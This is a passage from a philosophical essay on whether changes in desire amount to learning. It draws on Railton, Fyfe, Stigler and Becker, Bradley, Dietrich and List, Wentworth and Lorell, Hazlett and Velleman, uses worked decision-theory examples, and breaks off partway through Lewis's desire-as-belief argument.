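Richard Chappell had a similar worry about an earlier paper of Railton's. In *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), he considers someone who wants to try an exotic fruit because he expects a new and pleasant taste, and he notes that this sounds purely instrumental. He then distinguishes five ways in which a desire might be related to the expectation that regulates it. Suppose the lawyer expected absorbing work. Her desire to be a partner could have been:

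1. Instrumental: she wants absorbing work, and partnership is only a means to it, so any equally absorbing job would do.
2. Purely ultimate: she wants to be a partner for its own sake and has no favourable expectation beyond that.
3. Conjunctive: she wants to be a partner *and* to find the work absorbing. An absorbing job elsewhere would not do, and neither would a dull partnership.
4. Conditional: she wants to be a partner provided that the work is absorbing. If it is dull, the desire lapses, whereas a conjunctive desire would be frustrated.
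5. Contingent: she wants to be a partner for its own sake, and she gets what she wants even if the work is dull. But the desire causally depends on her expectation, so disappointment makes her lose it.

On Fyfe's reading, her desire is instrumental, so the dull work corrects her belief about means, and she wants absorbing work as much as before. Experience can't correct a purely ultimate desire in the way Railton describes, because such a desire comes with no expectation that experience could disappoint. Chappell suggests that Railton might think theorists invented such desires and real people don't have them. If her desire is conjunctive, she discovers that she hasn't got what she wants, but she can go on wanting it. If it is conditional, she only ever wanted partnership on a condition. She stops wanting it when she learns that the condition doesn't hold, so her desire only seems to have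 changed.

So an intrinsic desire changes through disappointment only if it is contingent. Chappell's best guess is that Railton has this structure in mind, with a person's ultimate desires regulating one another. But this kind of change can also look the least like learning, because a brute psychological mechanism might produce it. In Chappell's example, someone wants ice cream but gets a painful brain freeze every time she eats it. Eventually she develops an aversion to ice cream for its own sake, which persists even after she learns how to avoid the pain.

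Her aversion fails the working test because it no longer responds to evidence about how eating ice cream would turn out. But suppose she eats ice cream slowly for a month, enjoys it, and comes to want it again. Her desire is still contingent, but it now rises and falls with how satisfying ice cream is for her. A contingent desire can therefore change through learning or mere conditioning, depending on what the mechanism responds to. Chappell adds that the process might instead be rational because the person has a higher-order desire to keep only desires that meet their expectations. But this again raises Tooming's question about what makes a higher-order desire correct.

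Chappell's distinctions also suggest asking the lawyer whether she got what she wanted. In the comments on his post, he discusses someone who eats a peach because he thinks he won't get another for months, and then learns that there are plenty. Chappell thinks this person did get what he wanted, although he might have wanted it less if he had known. If the lawyer says she got what she wanted but no longer wants it, her desire was probably contingent. If she says she never got it, the instrumental or conjunctive reading fits better. Her statement that this isn't the life she wants "after all" could mean either.

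### Weight gain, hunger and familiarity

Fyfe grants in *On Desire 2018. Part 51* (2018) that people learn desires, but he thinks they learn them differently from beliefs. A desire can change in response to experience without getting closer to anything correct. In *On Desire 2018. Part 52* he compares such a change to gaining weight from eating a lot of chocolate cake, and he later remarks that nobody gains weight by discovering their true weight. He thinks experience gives people likes and dislikes much as it gives them scars.

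This is a good objection to anyone who infers learning from change alone, and it raises some difficulty for Tooming. He treats desires that persist through deep disappointment as cases in which the updating process hasn't worked properly. But body weight also responds to food in a fairly regular way, and this doesn't make any particular weight correct. Tooming sets aside general objections to deriving norms from the nature of a mental state, so he doesn't fully answer this one. Railton can reply that if a desire includes an expectation about its object, experience can conflict with that expectation, whereas a person's weight includes no expectation about cake that eating it could disappoint.

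Fyfe's other examples support his opponents more than he suggests. After a poisonous mushroom makes her sick, a person may pick every mushroom out of her food, both to avoid getting sick again and because she now dislikes mushrooms for their own sake. If satisfaction is the standard, this change may well be for the worse, since she would have enjoyed most of the mushrooms she now refuses. Under Tooming's standard, therefore, not every change that follows an experience counts as learning.

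Fyfe also points out that when two people have contradictory beliefs, one of them must be mistaken, whereas two people can want opposite things without either being mistaken. But that is also possible if the standard for judging desires varies from person to person. One lawyer may thrive in a job that disappoints another, so neither need be mistaken if only one of them wants it.

Hunger is a harder case. People want food less as they eat, and Fyfe says it would be odd to describe this as discovering that eating was never worth much. Railton could set hunger aside as a drive, but a better reply is that the value of eating depends on the eater's state. A diner might expect a value of 0.9 from the first course when he is hungry and 0.1 from a fifth when he is full, and be right both times. He wants less food because he is fuller, not because he made a prediction error, and he keeps a standing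 desire for dinner, so he will want to eat again tomorrow. Railton can therefore accept that this is a mere change in what the diner wants.

Familiarity also makes it hard to say that experience corrects desires. Railton quotes Hume's remark that things lose their value in our eyes when we have long been accustomed to them. Fyfe suggests that we may have evolved to ignore what is constant, such as the hum of a fan, so that we can attend to what is new. Suppose a couple buy a flat for its sea view, and the value they experience from the view is 0.9 in the first month but 0.4 after two years. The update rule will lower the value they assign to the view towards 0.4. They were wrong if they expected the delight to last, but they weren't wrong about the first month, because the experienced value itself has fallen. We can't use the rule to decide whether the first month or the second year is the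 better guide to what the view is worth. Tooming leaves open the possibility that lasting satisfaction is better than satisfaction that fades quickly, but that would be a further standard for judging satisfaction itself.

### Where the two sides part

Suppose the lawyer did want partnership for its own sake and satisfaction is the standard. She was disappointed while she still wanted to be a partner, so at least at first, her disappointment did not result from losing the desire. Later it might, since people often find work duller when they no longer want to do it. Her valuation moved from 0.8 towards 0.3 because of what she experienced in the job. All three conditions of the working test hold, so one of her states changed through learning.

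Fyfe could accept all of this and say that the state that learned was her belief about what the job would be like. Railton and Tooming hold that her desire learned, because the expectation guides the desire from within and disappointment changes how strongly she favours its object. The two views suggest different predictions, so they disagree about more than where to draw the boundary of a desire. Suppose another graduate reads a reliable survey of a thousand partners very like her, which puts their satisfaction at 0.3. If her desire rests on an ordinary belief about the job, it should weaken about as much as the lawyer's did once she accepts the survey. If desires have a learning process of their own, she might sincerely accept the survey and still want partnership almost as much until the job itself disappoints her. Experiments on reward can help show how far wanting fails to follow belief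 in this way.

Such experiments would not show what the standard is. Fyfe's main objection is that things have no "actual value" for desires to match. This is a problem for Railton, who says that a newly learned desire should correspond to a genuine value. Tooming needs only facts about what satisfies people, which Fyfe has no reason to deny. But Tooming's standard is modest. If hurting someone would satisfy a man, his desire to do it could be correct as a desire, although Tooming adds that the man might still have good reason not to have it, all things considered.

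Fyfe can also ask why some outcomes satisfy a person and others don't. If the reason is always that the satisfying outcomes fit other things the person already wants, then experience shows people how their desires fit together but never that an intrinsic desire was mistaken. To resist this, Railton and Tooming need at least some cases in which a person gets what she wanted for its own sake and is dissatisfied, and none of her other desires explains why.

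## Is the person learning about something that stays fixed?

The lawyer may have learned what she wants, as she says, even if none of her basic desires was mistaken. Perhaps what she values stayed the same, and she only became better informed about it or about how to get it. What she values would then be a latent target, a fixed fact that is partly hidden from her. Her desires at any time would be estimates of it. Economists and decision theorists have explained many changes of preference this way, and some hope to explain every such change this way.

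### Old values, new preference

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a formula in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) that shows how this could work. The desirability of a proposition A, written V(A), measures how much a person would welcome its being true:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × V(w)

Each w is a possible world, a complete way things might turn out. P(w | A) is the person's credence that w is the actual world if A is true, and V(w) is how much they value that world. We get the desirability of A by multiplying these two numbers for each world and adding up the results.

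Suppose a graduate is considering a job worth 10 to her if it is satisfying and 0 if it is not. Her credence that it will be satisfying is 0.8, so the desirability of taking it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. She takes it, has some bad months, and her credence falls to 0.3. The desirability of staying is now 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. She would now leave for a job at another firm with a desirability of 5, which she would have turned down before. But a satisfying job is still worth 10 to her and an unsatisfying one 0, so her basic values have not changed.

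A little evidence can produce this reversal. If bad months are three times as likely in a job that won't satisfy her as in one that will, Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising credences, lowers her credence that the job will satisfy her from 0.8 to 0.57 after one bad month and to 0.31 after two.

This is Hume's story about the disagreeable fruit with numbers added. The formula alone doesn't support the story, because it relates values and credences at one time and doesn't restrict how either may change. The graduate might have kept thinking the job was 80 per cent likely to be satisfying, while her value for a satisfying job dropped to 3.75. The desirability of staying would still be 0.8 × 3.75 = 3. To find out which happened, we would have to measure her credence separately, for instance by asking what odds she would accept on a bet that she will give the job a good rating next year.

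### Tastes like the Rocky Mountains

The boldest claim that basic values don't change comes from the economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they want economists to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, broadly understood, rather than accept "tastes changed" as the explanation.

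Their main device is to separate what people buy from what they ultimately want. A household uses goods, time and skill to produce "commodities" such as music appreciation, and its tastes concern only the commodities. In the case of music:

U = U(M, Z) and M = M(t, S)

Utility depends on music appreciation and on other commodities. Appreciation depends on the time spent on music and on skill, which comes from earlier listening and from education. As skill grows, an hour of listening produces more appreciation.

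This fits the man who makes himself listen to free jazz for a year. Suppose an hour of listening gives him one unit of appreciation at first and four units after a year. Each unit now takes a quarter of an hour instead of an hour, so he seeks more of them. Whether he also spends more time listening depends on how many more he wants. If he used to get four units a week and now wants eight, he needs only two hours a week instead of four. If he now wants 32, he will listen for eight hours. Either way, his taste for music appreciation is the same as before.

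Experience has the opposite effect with heroin. Stigler and Becker call the commodity "euphoria" and assume that each use makes later euphoria harder to produce. If the user's demand for euphoria is not very sensitive to its price, he takes increasing amounts of heroin even as his euphoria declines. In their model, advertising changes what people believe about a product. The woman who craves the watch may always have wanted social distinction, and the advertisements have led her to think the watch provides it.

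Even if tastes are this stable, many of these changes aren't learning about a target. The jazz listener has acquired a skill but hasn't learned anything about his own values. The woman has acquired a belief that may well be false. Stigler and Becker allow for this when they describe the knowledge that advertising produces as "real or fancied". A person's taste can therefore stay fixed while their information gets worse, which makes their desire a worse estimate of what would satisfy that taste.

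It is also hard to see what could show that tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly. They call it trivial in one sense, because it only tells economists to apply standard economic reasoning as widely as possible, and they ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. A writer in Mises Daily complains that they have defined changes in taste out of existence. This is a little unfair, because their models do make predictions. For example, a tax should reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good less than their use of a beneficially addictive one. But if that prediction failed, an economist could replace this model of addiction with one that posits a different commodity, and still believe in stable tastes.

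Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, replies that the assumptions about belief used to keep tastes constant may be just as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. For example, if addictive drugs such as heroin act directly on the brain's "wanting" system, it would be surprising for them to leave every basic desire unchanged. Someone who claims that an addict's taste for euphoria has not changed needs evidence beyond the fact that a model can be made to fit.

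### Finding out one's own utility

Stigler and Becker's consumers know what they ultimately want, but real people are often unsure. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) use a theory they had introduced in the 1970s for people who do not know their own utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Such a person expects some utility from an outcome, compares it with the utility they actually get, and uses any difference to revise the expectation by Bayes's rule. The economist Herbert Simon had made the same point about cheese, which an organism must eat to learn how much it likes it.

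Unlike Railton's account of desire, adaptive utility assumes that a person already has a fixed utility function and that learning changes only their estimate of it.

Uncertainty of this kind affects what it is sensible to choose. Suppose a graduate doesn't know whether she is the sort of person who loves legal work. Her credence is 0.5 that a year of it is worth 10 to her and 0.5 that it is worth 0, and she already knows that a year of teaching is worth 6. If she had only one year to work, she should teach, because the expected value of law is 5. If she has ten years, she should try law first:

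- Teaching for all ten years gives her 60.
- A year of law gives her 5 on average. If she loves it, she stays and gets 90 from the other nine years. If not, she teaches and gets 54. The average of these is 72, which makes 77 in total.

Cyert and DeGroot describe such exploration as an investment in information. The more someone explores early on, the sooner they can work out their utility function. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, notes that the theory had received little attention since its introduction. He argues that people who accept the traditional axioms of rational preference but are unsure of their own preferences should maximize expected adaptive utility, which takes this uncertainty into account.

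The calculation assumes that a year of law reveals what the graduate is like without changing her. Suppose instead that almost anyone who spends a year among people who admire successful lawyers comes to enjoy the work. At the end of the year she would love it, and her experience would look the same as if she had discovered a love of law she already had. She couldn't use the theory to work out which had happened, because it assumes that she made a discovery.

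### Changes that information does not explain

Bradley compares three models of preference change, which differ in what can change. Suppose again that a satisfying job is worth 10 to the graduate and an unsatisfying one 0. Her credence that the job will satisfy her is 0.3 if the hours are long and 0.9 if they are not. She thinks there is a one in six chance of long hours, so her overall credence is 0.8 and the desirability of the job is 8.

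| Model | What can change | What stays fixed | Example | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | Prior beliefs and basic desires | She learns for certain that the hours are long | 3 |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | Basic desires | A rumour raises her credence in long hours to 0.5 | 6 |
| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and basic desires | None of the three | After a serious illness, even a satisfying job is worth only 5 to her | 4 |

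Only generalised conditioning works without a fixed target, though it still has rules about what else should change. The new desirability of any prospect is the average of the new desirabilities of the ways it could come true, weighted by their new probabilities. So after her illness, the graduate should also be less keen to move to a city where she would have such a job. But the initial drop from 10 to 5 is an input to the model. The model can therefore show that her other preferences now fit the drop, but not that the drop was correct.

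An earlier paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007), treats preference change as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, rather than as the mechanical result of intrinsic desires and new information. Making a judgement sounds closer to learning, since people can judge well or badly. But if the graduate is making up her mind about how much a satisfying job is worth, we still need to know what would make her judgement a good one. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff 2013) criticises Bradley's model as unrealistic and says it neglects an important way in which preferences change.

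Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, offer an account of what happens when preferences change without new information. Every option has many dimensions, such as the convenience and fuel efficiency of a car, but only some of these affect a person's preferences at a given time. They call these dimensions motivationally salient. If S is the set of salient dimensions, the utility of an option x is:

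u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), adding over the dimensions j in S

Here x_j is the option's position on dimension j, and v_j(x_j) is the value the person gives that position. Dietrich and List prove that preferences have this form under two conditions, provided at least three dimensions can make a difference. Roughly, people must be indifferent between options that match on every salient dimension, and a newly salient dimension may change their preference between two options only if the options differ on it.

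Suppose an SUV scores 9 for convenience and 2 for efficiency, while a small car scores 4 and 8. A buyer who cares only about convenience prefers the SUV, 9 to 4. If he starts to care about efficiency too, he prefers the small car, 12 to 11. He knew all along that the SUV used a lot of petrol, so he has no new information about either car. Dietrich and List use cars to illustrate a real shift in what people bought. They grant that fuel also became more expensive, but presume, without giving data, that preferences would have changed anyway.

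Someone who thinks the target is fixed can point out that the values v_j never change in this model. Perhaps the buyer's real values are the sum over *all* dimensions, and he gets closer to them whenever another dimension becomes salient. But dimensions can also stop being salient. Dietrich and List describe a poor person who becomes rich and stops caring about the features of options that matter to the poor, without forgetting any facts about poverty.

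Losing a dimension would not always be a mistake, either. In another of their examples, someone with racist preferences gives them up after bonding with a neighbour of a different race. If this person's real values were the sum over all dimensions, race would still count among them, and giving up racism would move the person away from what they really valued. To avoid this result, the defender has to say which dimensions belong in the target, and the model doesn't provide a way to choose them.

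Dietrich and List also mention a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. He presumably knew before the crash how easily a life can end, so it isn't clear that he learned this from it. They argue that to redescribe such cases as changes in information, a theorist has to credit people with beliefs about a much larger and less natural set of possibilities. They think this makes the theory psychologically implausible, even if it can be made to work.

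### Reward as evidence

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell think that people constantly learn about their own values, which they distinguish from merely adapting. An animal can adapt to its surroundings without representing anything, whereas learning *about* something means updating a representation of it. When people say that they thought they wanted something but found it dull, they seem to be reporting a belief about their values. Wentworth and Lorell infer that the brain does hold such beliefs. In their view, reward, the brain's signal that something is good or bad, is evidence about what people value rather than the thing they value.

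In their example, a man tries escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, enjoys the taste and concludes that they are good. Then he finds out what they are, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Someone tells him that they are healthy, and since he already values health, his estimate rises again without any new reward. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, whatever his values were, so the disgust is weaker evidence than he thought.

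Statisticians call this last step "explaining away", and it follows from probability theory. Suppose the man assigns a probability of 0.3 to eating larvae being against his values and 0.5 to his having an automatic aversion to insects. Suppose also that the two are independent, and that he feels disgust if and only if at least one is true. Feeling disgust should raise the first probability from 0.3 to 0.46. If he then becomes certain that he has the aversion, it should fall back to 0.3.

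A lawyer who was depressed for her whole first year as a partner could give less weight to her disappointment under this reasoning, but not under the simple update rule.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agreed that desires shift as people learn and think. But he objected that learning about something implies that there is a fact of the matter and that beliefs converge on it more or less steadily. He does not think there is any such thing as "our values" that desires gradually converge on.

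Wentworth and Lorell accepted his point about what "learning about" implies. They replied that they were describing how the brain reasons, and that it reasons as though there were real values to discover. Whether there are any, they said, is a separate question. They compared the brain to a program built on the fixed assumption that it is in a simulated grid, when its input is pictures from a webcam. The program will keep estimating the positions of objects in the grid, even though there are no such objects.

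This answer removes the part of Wentworth and Lorell's view that would make changes of desire count as learning. The working test requires a standard, and a brain could reason exactly as they describe even if no standard existed. They do suggest a sense in which values might be real, by comparing them to a computer-generated apple on a television. The apple exists only on the screen, but viewers can still find out about it, and if half the picture turns blue they will blame the television. In this comparison, values are a pattern that shows up in a person's rewards. If the apple slowly turned into a different one, they would count that as a change in the values themselves, so even this kind of target need not stay fixed.

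A critic asked how anyone could tell whether a person's rewards are distorted or the account of what she values needs to change. Suppose a woman who loves singing finds it meaningless while she is ill. She could say that illness distorts her rewards, or that what she values is singing when she is well. Her rewards fit both explanations equally well.

Wentworth responded that data often leave a hidden quantity partly uncertain, and that people's prior assumptions settle the rest. He gave the temperature of a gas as an example, but someone who knew the speed of every particle would have almost no uncertainty left about the temperature. That is much less true of the critic's main example. Some people would happily spend their lives in a machine that gave them wonderful experiences, and others find the idea horrifying. If two such people have had similar rewards and differ only in their prior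 assumptions, the rewards can't show which of them is right about their values, or even that either could be wrong.

### What would show that there is a target?

We can always find some fixed target that fits what a person has chosen. The man who ordered steak for three years and then lentils for a fortnight could have a single unchanging preference, for steak up to a certain date and lentils after it. A less contrived explanation would be that he has always wanted to be healthy and has changed his mind about what is good for him. We could have said the same if he had switched to fish or gone back to steak. A hypothesis that fits every possible sequence of choices doesn't explain the one that occurred, and there is a formal proof that a person's preferences can't be inferred from choices alone. Defining the target as what he would want if he were fully informed isn't enough either, because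 what he ended up wanting might depend on how he got the information.

To be worth believing, the claim that there is a target has to rule something out. Three kinds of observation would support it.

**Convergence from different starting points.** Suppose some graduates start out eager to practise law and others reluctant, but they are otherwise alike and try the same range of jobs for several years. If their desires are estimates of a target, their initial enthusiasm should affect those desires less as they gain experience, just as a person's initial credence matters less as evidence accumulates. But social pressure could also make them converge, as when everyone sees the same watch advertisements. To help separate the two explanations, the test should include graduates at firms with different cultures. If they converge only within each firm, the firm's culture is a better explanation than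 a target.

**Independence of order.** Under Bayes's rule, the same evidence about a fixed fact leads to the same credence regardless of the order in which it arrives. Suppose a year of law followed by a year of teaching left people preferring law, while the same two years in reverse left similar people preferring teaching. We would suspect that the first year had shaped what they wanted.

Small or temporary effects of order would matter little, because the simple update rule produces them too. If someone starts at 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.2, an experience worth 0 followed by one worth 1 takes them to 0.52, and the reverse order takes them to 0.48. After ten more identical experiences in both cases, the gap is less than 0.005. Only lasting effects are evidence against a target, and Stigler and Becker could still say that tastes were stable but people had acquired different skills, as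 when someone gets more out of free jazz because they started with easier music.

Someone who claims that a person is learning about a fixed target should be able to predict where that person's desires will settle. A researcher could give graduates a few sample weeks of different kinds of work, record how satisfying they find each kind, and forecast what each graduate will want in five years. The forecast should be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as predicting that graduates will want whatever their colleagues want. It should also depend on evidence about what suits them, since a change can be predictable without being a discovery, as the maturing of a wine often is.

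These observations concern one desire at a time, and the results could differ from one desire to another. How sweet someone likes their tea may well settle at the same level wherever they start, while their choice of career depends heavily on which job they happened to try first. For *all* changes of preference to be discoveries about a fixed target, every desire would have to settle in the same place regardless of its starting point, and the changes in salience that Dietrich and List describe make that unlikely.

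A desire could also meet all three conditions without having been learned. People who start smoking with different attitudes to cigarettes may all end up craving them, whatever order their other experiences came in, and a doctor could have predicted this. But nicotine would produce the craving whether or not smoking was worth wanting, so the craving is not a response to evidence about whether it was.

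## Can a desire be right or wrong about what is good?

Asking whether smoking is worth wanting assumes that some things are worth wanting and others are not. Many philosophers build this assumption into their account of desire by holding that people want things "under the guise of the good", meaning that to desire something is partly to see it as good. *Goodness and Desire* (Boyle and Lavin, 2010) traces the idea from Aristotle through Aquinas and Kant to Anscombe. If the idea is right, a desire could be judged by whether its object is good, as a belief is judged by whether it is true. The belief that a train leaves at 10.15 is wrong if the train leaves at 10.05, and the desire to be a partner in a law firm would likewise be wrong if being a partner isn't good.

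This standard is stricter than Tooming's standard of subjective satisfaction. If hurting people is bad, then by this standard a desire to hurt someone is incorrect, no matter how satisfying it would be to hurt them.

### Belief, appearance or correctness condition

Suppose a man wants a third glass of wine but says there is nothing good about having it. Philosophers who connect desire with goodness describe him in different ways.

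Alex Gregory argues in *Desire as Belief* (2021) that a desire is just a belief with normative content, roughly that there is a reason to do something. On this view, the drinker believes he has a reason to drink the wine, perhaps that it would taste nice, even if he denies it. If he stopped believing this, he would stop wanting the wine. Reasoning could then change even an intrinsic desire, as it changes other beliefs. The view easily explains how a change in desire could count as learning, but it has more trouble with addicts who crave a drug that they believe is doing them nothing but harm. Gregory would have to find something they still count in its favour, such as relief from the craving.

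Graham Oddie compares desires to perceptions. A straight stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and the wine could likewise look good to the drinker even though he believes it isn't. Dennis Stampe also treats desires as appearances of the good, but Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, classifies his view differently. On Oddie's view, the desire represents that drinking the wine would be good. On views like Stampe's, the desire represents only drinking the wine, and desiring is itself a way of presenting this as good, much as believing is a way of presenting something as true. Views like Stampe's make it easier to explain how small children can want things before they have any concept of goodness. Boswell thinks views like Oddie's can explain this too, if people can represent something as good without having the concept.

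Allan Hazlett's central claim is that a desire is accurate only if its object is good. The drinker's desire for a third glass is therefore inaccurate if that glass wouldn't be good, whether or not he believes it would be.

### Does the reason come from the desire?

One argument for the guise of the good starts from how people explain what they want. Boyle and Lavin point out that when we ask someone why she wants something, we expect her to say what is good about it, not how she came to want it. If the law graduate says that partners do interesting work, she has answered the question. If she says that she watched a lot of courtroom dramas as a child, she may have given the true cause of her desire, but we still don't know what she thinks is good about being a partner.

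Followers of Hume can accept that people talk this way but explain it differently. They may say that the work counts as a reason for her only because she already wants interesting work. *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good* (McCormack, 2022) uses an example that both sides can explain. Ruth is on a long flight, and her legs ache. She feels a strong desire to stretch them, and she seems to know without any reasoning that relief is a reason to do so. Followers of Hume can say that she has this reason because she wants to stretch, while their opponents can say that she wants to stretch because she is aware of the reason.

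If basic desires create reasons, a basic desire can never be wrong about there being some reason to fulfil it. It can be wrong about this only if reasons exist independently of the desire. McCormack thinks they do, and proposes that a desire is either an awareness of value or an illusion of it. Ruth's desire is an awareness, so it can give her conclusive grounds for thinking that she has a reason. Another person's desire might be an illusion that he is entitled to ignore. McCormack admits that accommodating both possibilities doesn't prove the proposal true. It does illustrate, though, that the working test requires things to be good independently of whether the person wants them.

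### Desire as knowledge

Hazlett (2021), in *Desire That Amounts to Knowledge*, goes further and argues that a desire can amount to knowledge in the same sense as a belief can. He relies on two assumptions:

1. Goodness is the correctness condition for desire.
2. Knowledge is apt mental representation. A representation is apt when it is accurate because of the person's competence and not by luck.

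Hazlett therefore concludes that a desire is knowledge if its object is good and the person wants it because she is competent at recognising what is good. She need not believe that it is good, and he illustrates his conclusion with cases in which someone lacks this belief.

Suppose a woman who grew up in a strict sect still believes that music is worthless. She lives next to a church, and she wants to leave her window open to hear the choir practise. She wants this most when the choir sings well, and hardly at all when it sings badly. If good singing is worth hearing and her desire depends on a real sensitivity to it, then on Hazlett's assumptions she knows how good the singing is, although she would deny that it is any good. A man who wants to hear the choir because a hypnotist told him to has a desire with the same object, so it is just as accurate, but it gives him no knowledge because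 it is accurate only by luck.

The woman might also have learned to want this. If overhearing the choir for years made her desire more discriminating, the change could pass the working test even though her beliefs about music stayed false. The Humean explanation of the lawyer's case, that the learning happened in the lawyer's beliefs, would not work here.

It is less clear that the woman's desire tracks goodness. She presumably enjoys good singing more than bad singing, so a desire that tracked only her own enjoyment would rise and fall in the same way. To tell which one her desire tracks, we would need singing that she enjoys but that isn't good, or good singing that she doesn't enjoy. People who disagree about whether desires track goodness will probably disagree about which singing that is. A follower of Hume will also reject the first assumption, and the argument can't persuade anyone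 who does. Hazlett supports that assumption with Anscombe's comparison of desire and belief, so the strength of his support depends largely on how closely the two resemble each other.

### What desire aims at

In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) argues that the comparison fails. He complains that philosophers describe an earnest person who pursues only what seems valuable, and leave out people who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk". But his main argument is about how people regulate their attitudes.

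Someone who believes that it is raining regards this as true, and so, in a way, does someone who assumes it for the sake of argument or imagines it in a daydream. The first attitude is a belief because evidence regulates it in a way designed to track the truth. The daydreamer keeps imagining rain for as long as it is pleasant. Only the believer is trying to be right about whether it is raining, and only the belief can justify other beliefs.

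Velleman then asks how desire differs from other attitudes with the same direction of fit. People can wish for something impossible, such as never having been born, and can hope that something is so when it already seems to be, but they can't desire either. So he suggests that desire aims at what is attainable, and he sees no comparable evidence that it aims at what is good. Desiring something means regarding it as good only in the weak sense that daydreaming about something means regarding it as true. He concludes that desires by themselves, like fantasies, justify nothing.

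The evidence about disappointment makes this less convincing. Partnership remained attainable for the lawyer, who could have kept it, yet she stopped wanting it. Something besides attainability therefore regulates desires like hers. But Railton and Tooming found that satisfaction regulates desires, so this reply to Velleman does little to support the view that desires aim at the good.

Velleman's own proposal, that desire aims at the attainable, also gives desires a standard. A traveller who wants to catch the last ferry, and then sees it leave, stops desiring to catch it and merely wishes that she had. If Velleman is right, evidence about what is attainable has moved her attitudes towards a standard that she didn't set. A Humean can say that the only learning was in her belief about the ferry. But even if her desire did learn from the evidence, she could never learn this way whether the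 ferry was worth catching.

### Wanting what is bad

Critics often point to desires for things that the person doesn't value. Boyle and Lavin recount the philosopher Gary Watson's example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, though he doesn't think injuring him would be good. Michael Stocker argues that when people are furious or jealous, harm to someone can be what attracts them. Milton's Satan makes pursuing evil a principle when he resolves, "Evil be thou my good".

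Boyle and Lavin reply that philosophers in Aristotle's tradition knew about such desires and interpreted them as a kind of mutiny, in which one part of the mind presents something as desirable while other parts deny that it is. They also argue that Stocker's jealous lover may see nothing good in the harm itself, but he wants to get even, and seeing an act as getting even means seeing it as good in at least one respect. They think a purely sadistic person would normally want something further, such as pleasure or power.

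Each of these redescriptions is plausible on its own, but together they raise the same difficulty that Hume's defenders had with cravings. A philosopher who is free to redescribe the object of any desire will always find something good about it. Boyle and Lavin accept that examples can't settle the dispute directly, because it is partly about what "desire" and "good" mean. They want to judge the thesis by whether it belongs to a sound theory of action.

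This defence also risks leaving little to learn. If getting even is good in one respect, and that is enough to make the squash player's desire correct, then hardly any desire is incorrect. Hazlett's version avoids this problem if it requires the object to be good, not merely to look good in some respect. The squash player's desire is then wrong, but wrong desires do not refute the standard, just as false beliefs do not show that belief has nothing to do with truth. Satan is harder to accommodate, because badness is what attracts him. But even his desire could be incorrect, as long as a desire can be incorrect when the person does not see its object as good.

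### Wanting one's own child to win

Two parents are watching a race, and each wants their own daughter to win. If a desire is correct only when the desired outcome is better than the alternative, at most one of these desires is correct. If the girls are equally deserving, probably neither is. The same applies to most of what people want for themselves and their families, so a large share of ordinary desires could be mistaken by this standard.

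Hazlett (2018), in *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, criticises three solutions to this problem and proposes that partial attitudes are a kind of illusion. A nearby tree takes up more of the view than an equally tall one further off. We can't stop seeing it that way, and it does no harm as long as we don't conclude that the nearer tree is taller. In the same way, a mother could go on wanting her daughter to win while accepting that it would be no better if she did.

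This view is consistent, but it has an odd result. Suppose the mother reflects on how much the other children matter, and her special concern for her daughter fades until she cares equally about every child in the race. Her desires would now be more accurate, and since they changed in response to evidence, she would have learned something. But most people would think something had gone wrong with her. Hazlett could answer that accuracy isn't all that matters, and that learning can leave someone worse off, as it did the patient who read her prognosis. Alternatively, a desire could count as correct if its object is good *for* the person or those close to her. Both parents can then be right, but this gives up the single standard that made goodness look like truth.

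Partial desires also support Tooming's objection that human desires don't respond reliably to absolute goodness. The mother's concern depends heavily on whose child is running, but a child's win is equally good whoever the parent is. One could reply that people are unreliable about many things, including small probabilities, yet truth is still the standard for their beliefs. This reply preserves goodness as a standard for desires, and Hazlett claims only that desires *sometimes* amount to knowledge. But the less often desires respond to evidence about goodness, the fewer changes in them will count as learning.

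### If nothing is good

If nothing is good, then by Hazlett's standard every desire is inaccurate, and the only way for people to make their desires more accurate is to stop wanting things. The lawyer would have made progress when she stopped wanting to be a partner, and would make more if she stopped wanting to see her friends.

In his 2024 book, *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, Hazlett starts from a person who believes that nothing matters. It seems irrational for this person to care about anything, just as it would be irrational to believe something while thinking it false. A follower of Hume can reply that no desire is irrational, so people may care about whatever they like. Hazlett can't, because he thinks desires can be irrational. Gregory (2026), in a review of the book, notes that it might still seem all right to have some desires even if nothing were good.

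The comparison with belief removes part of the problem, because a false belief can be rational if someone has good but misleading evidence for it. So if nothing is good, people who reasonably think some things are good have inaccurate desires but perhaps not irrational ones. The person who is convinced that nothing matters can't be defended this way. If it still seems reasonable for him to want his toothache to stop, that counts against treating goodness as the standard for desire, though it could also be a sign that he doesn't really believe that nothing matters.

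### Lewis's theorem

David Lewis used decision theory to try to refute one version of the view, the claim that a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. He made the argument in *Desire as belief* (1988) and again, more simply, in a 1996 sequel. Oddie thought the result, if sound, would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value, but he argued that it was not sound.

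Let A be a proposition, such as that a department appoints a certain candidate, and let G be the proposition that A is good. C stands for credence and V for desirability, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the form that Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, give it, the argument runs as follows:

1. The desirability of A equals the credence that A is good: V(A) = C(G).
2. This holds whatever the person learns. So if she learns that A is true, its desirability becomes her credence in G given A, which is C(G | A).
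3. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is.
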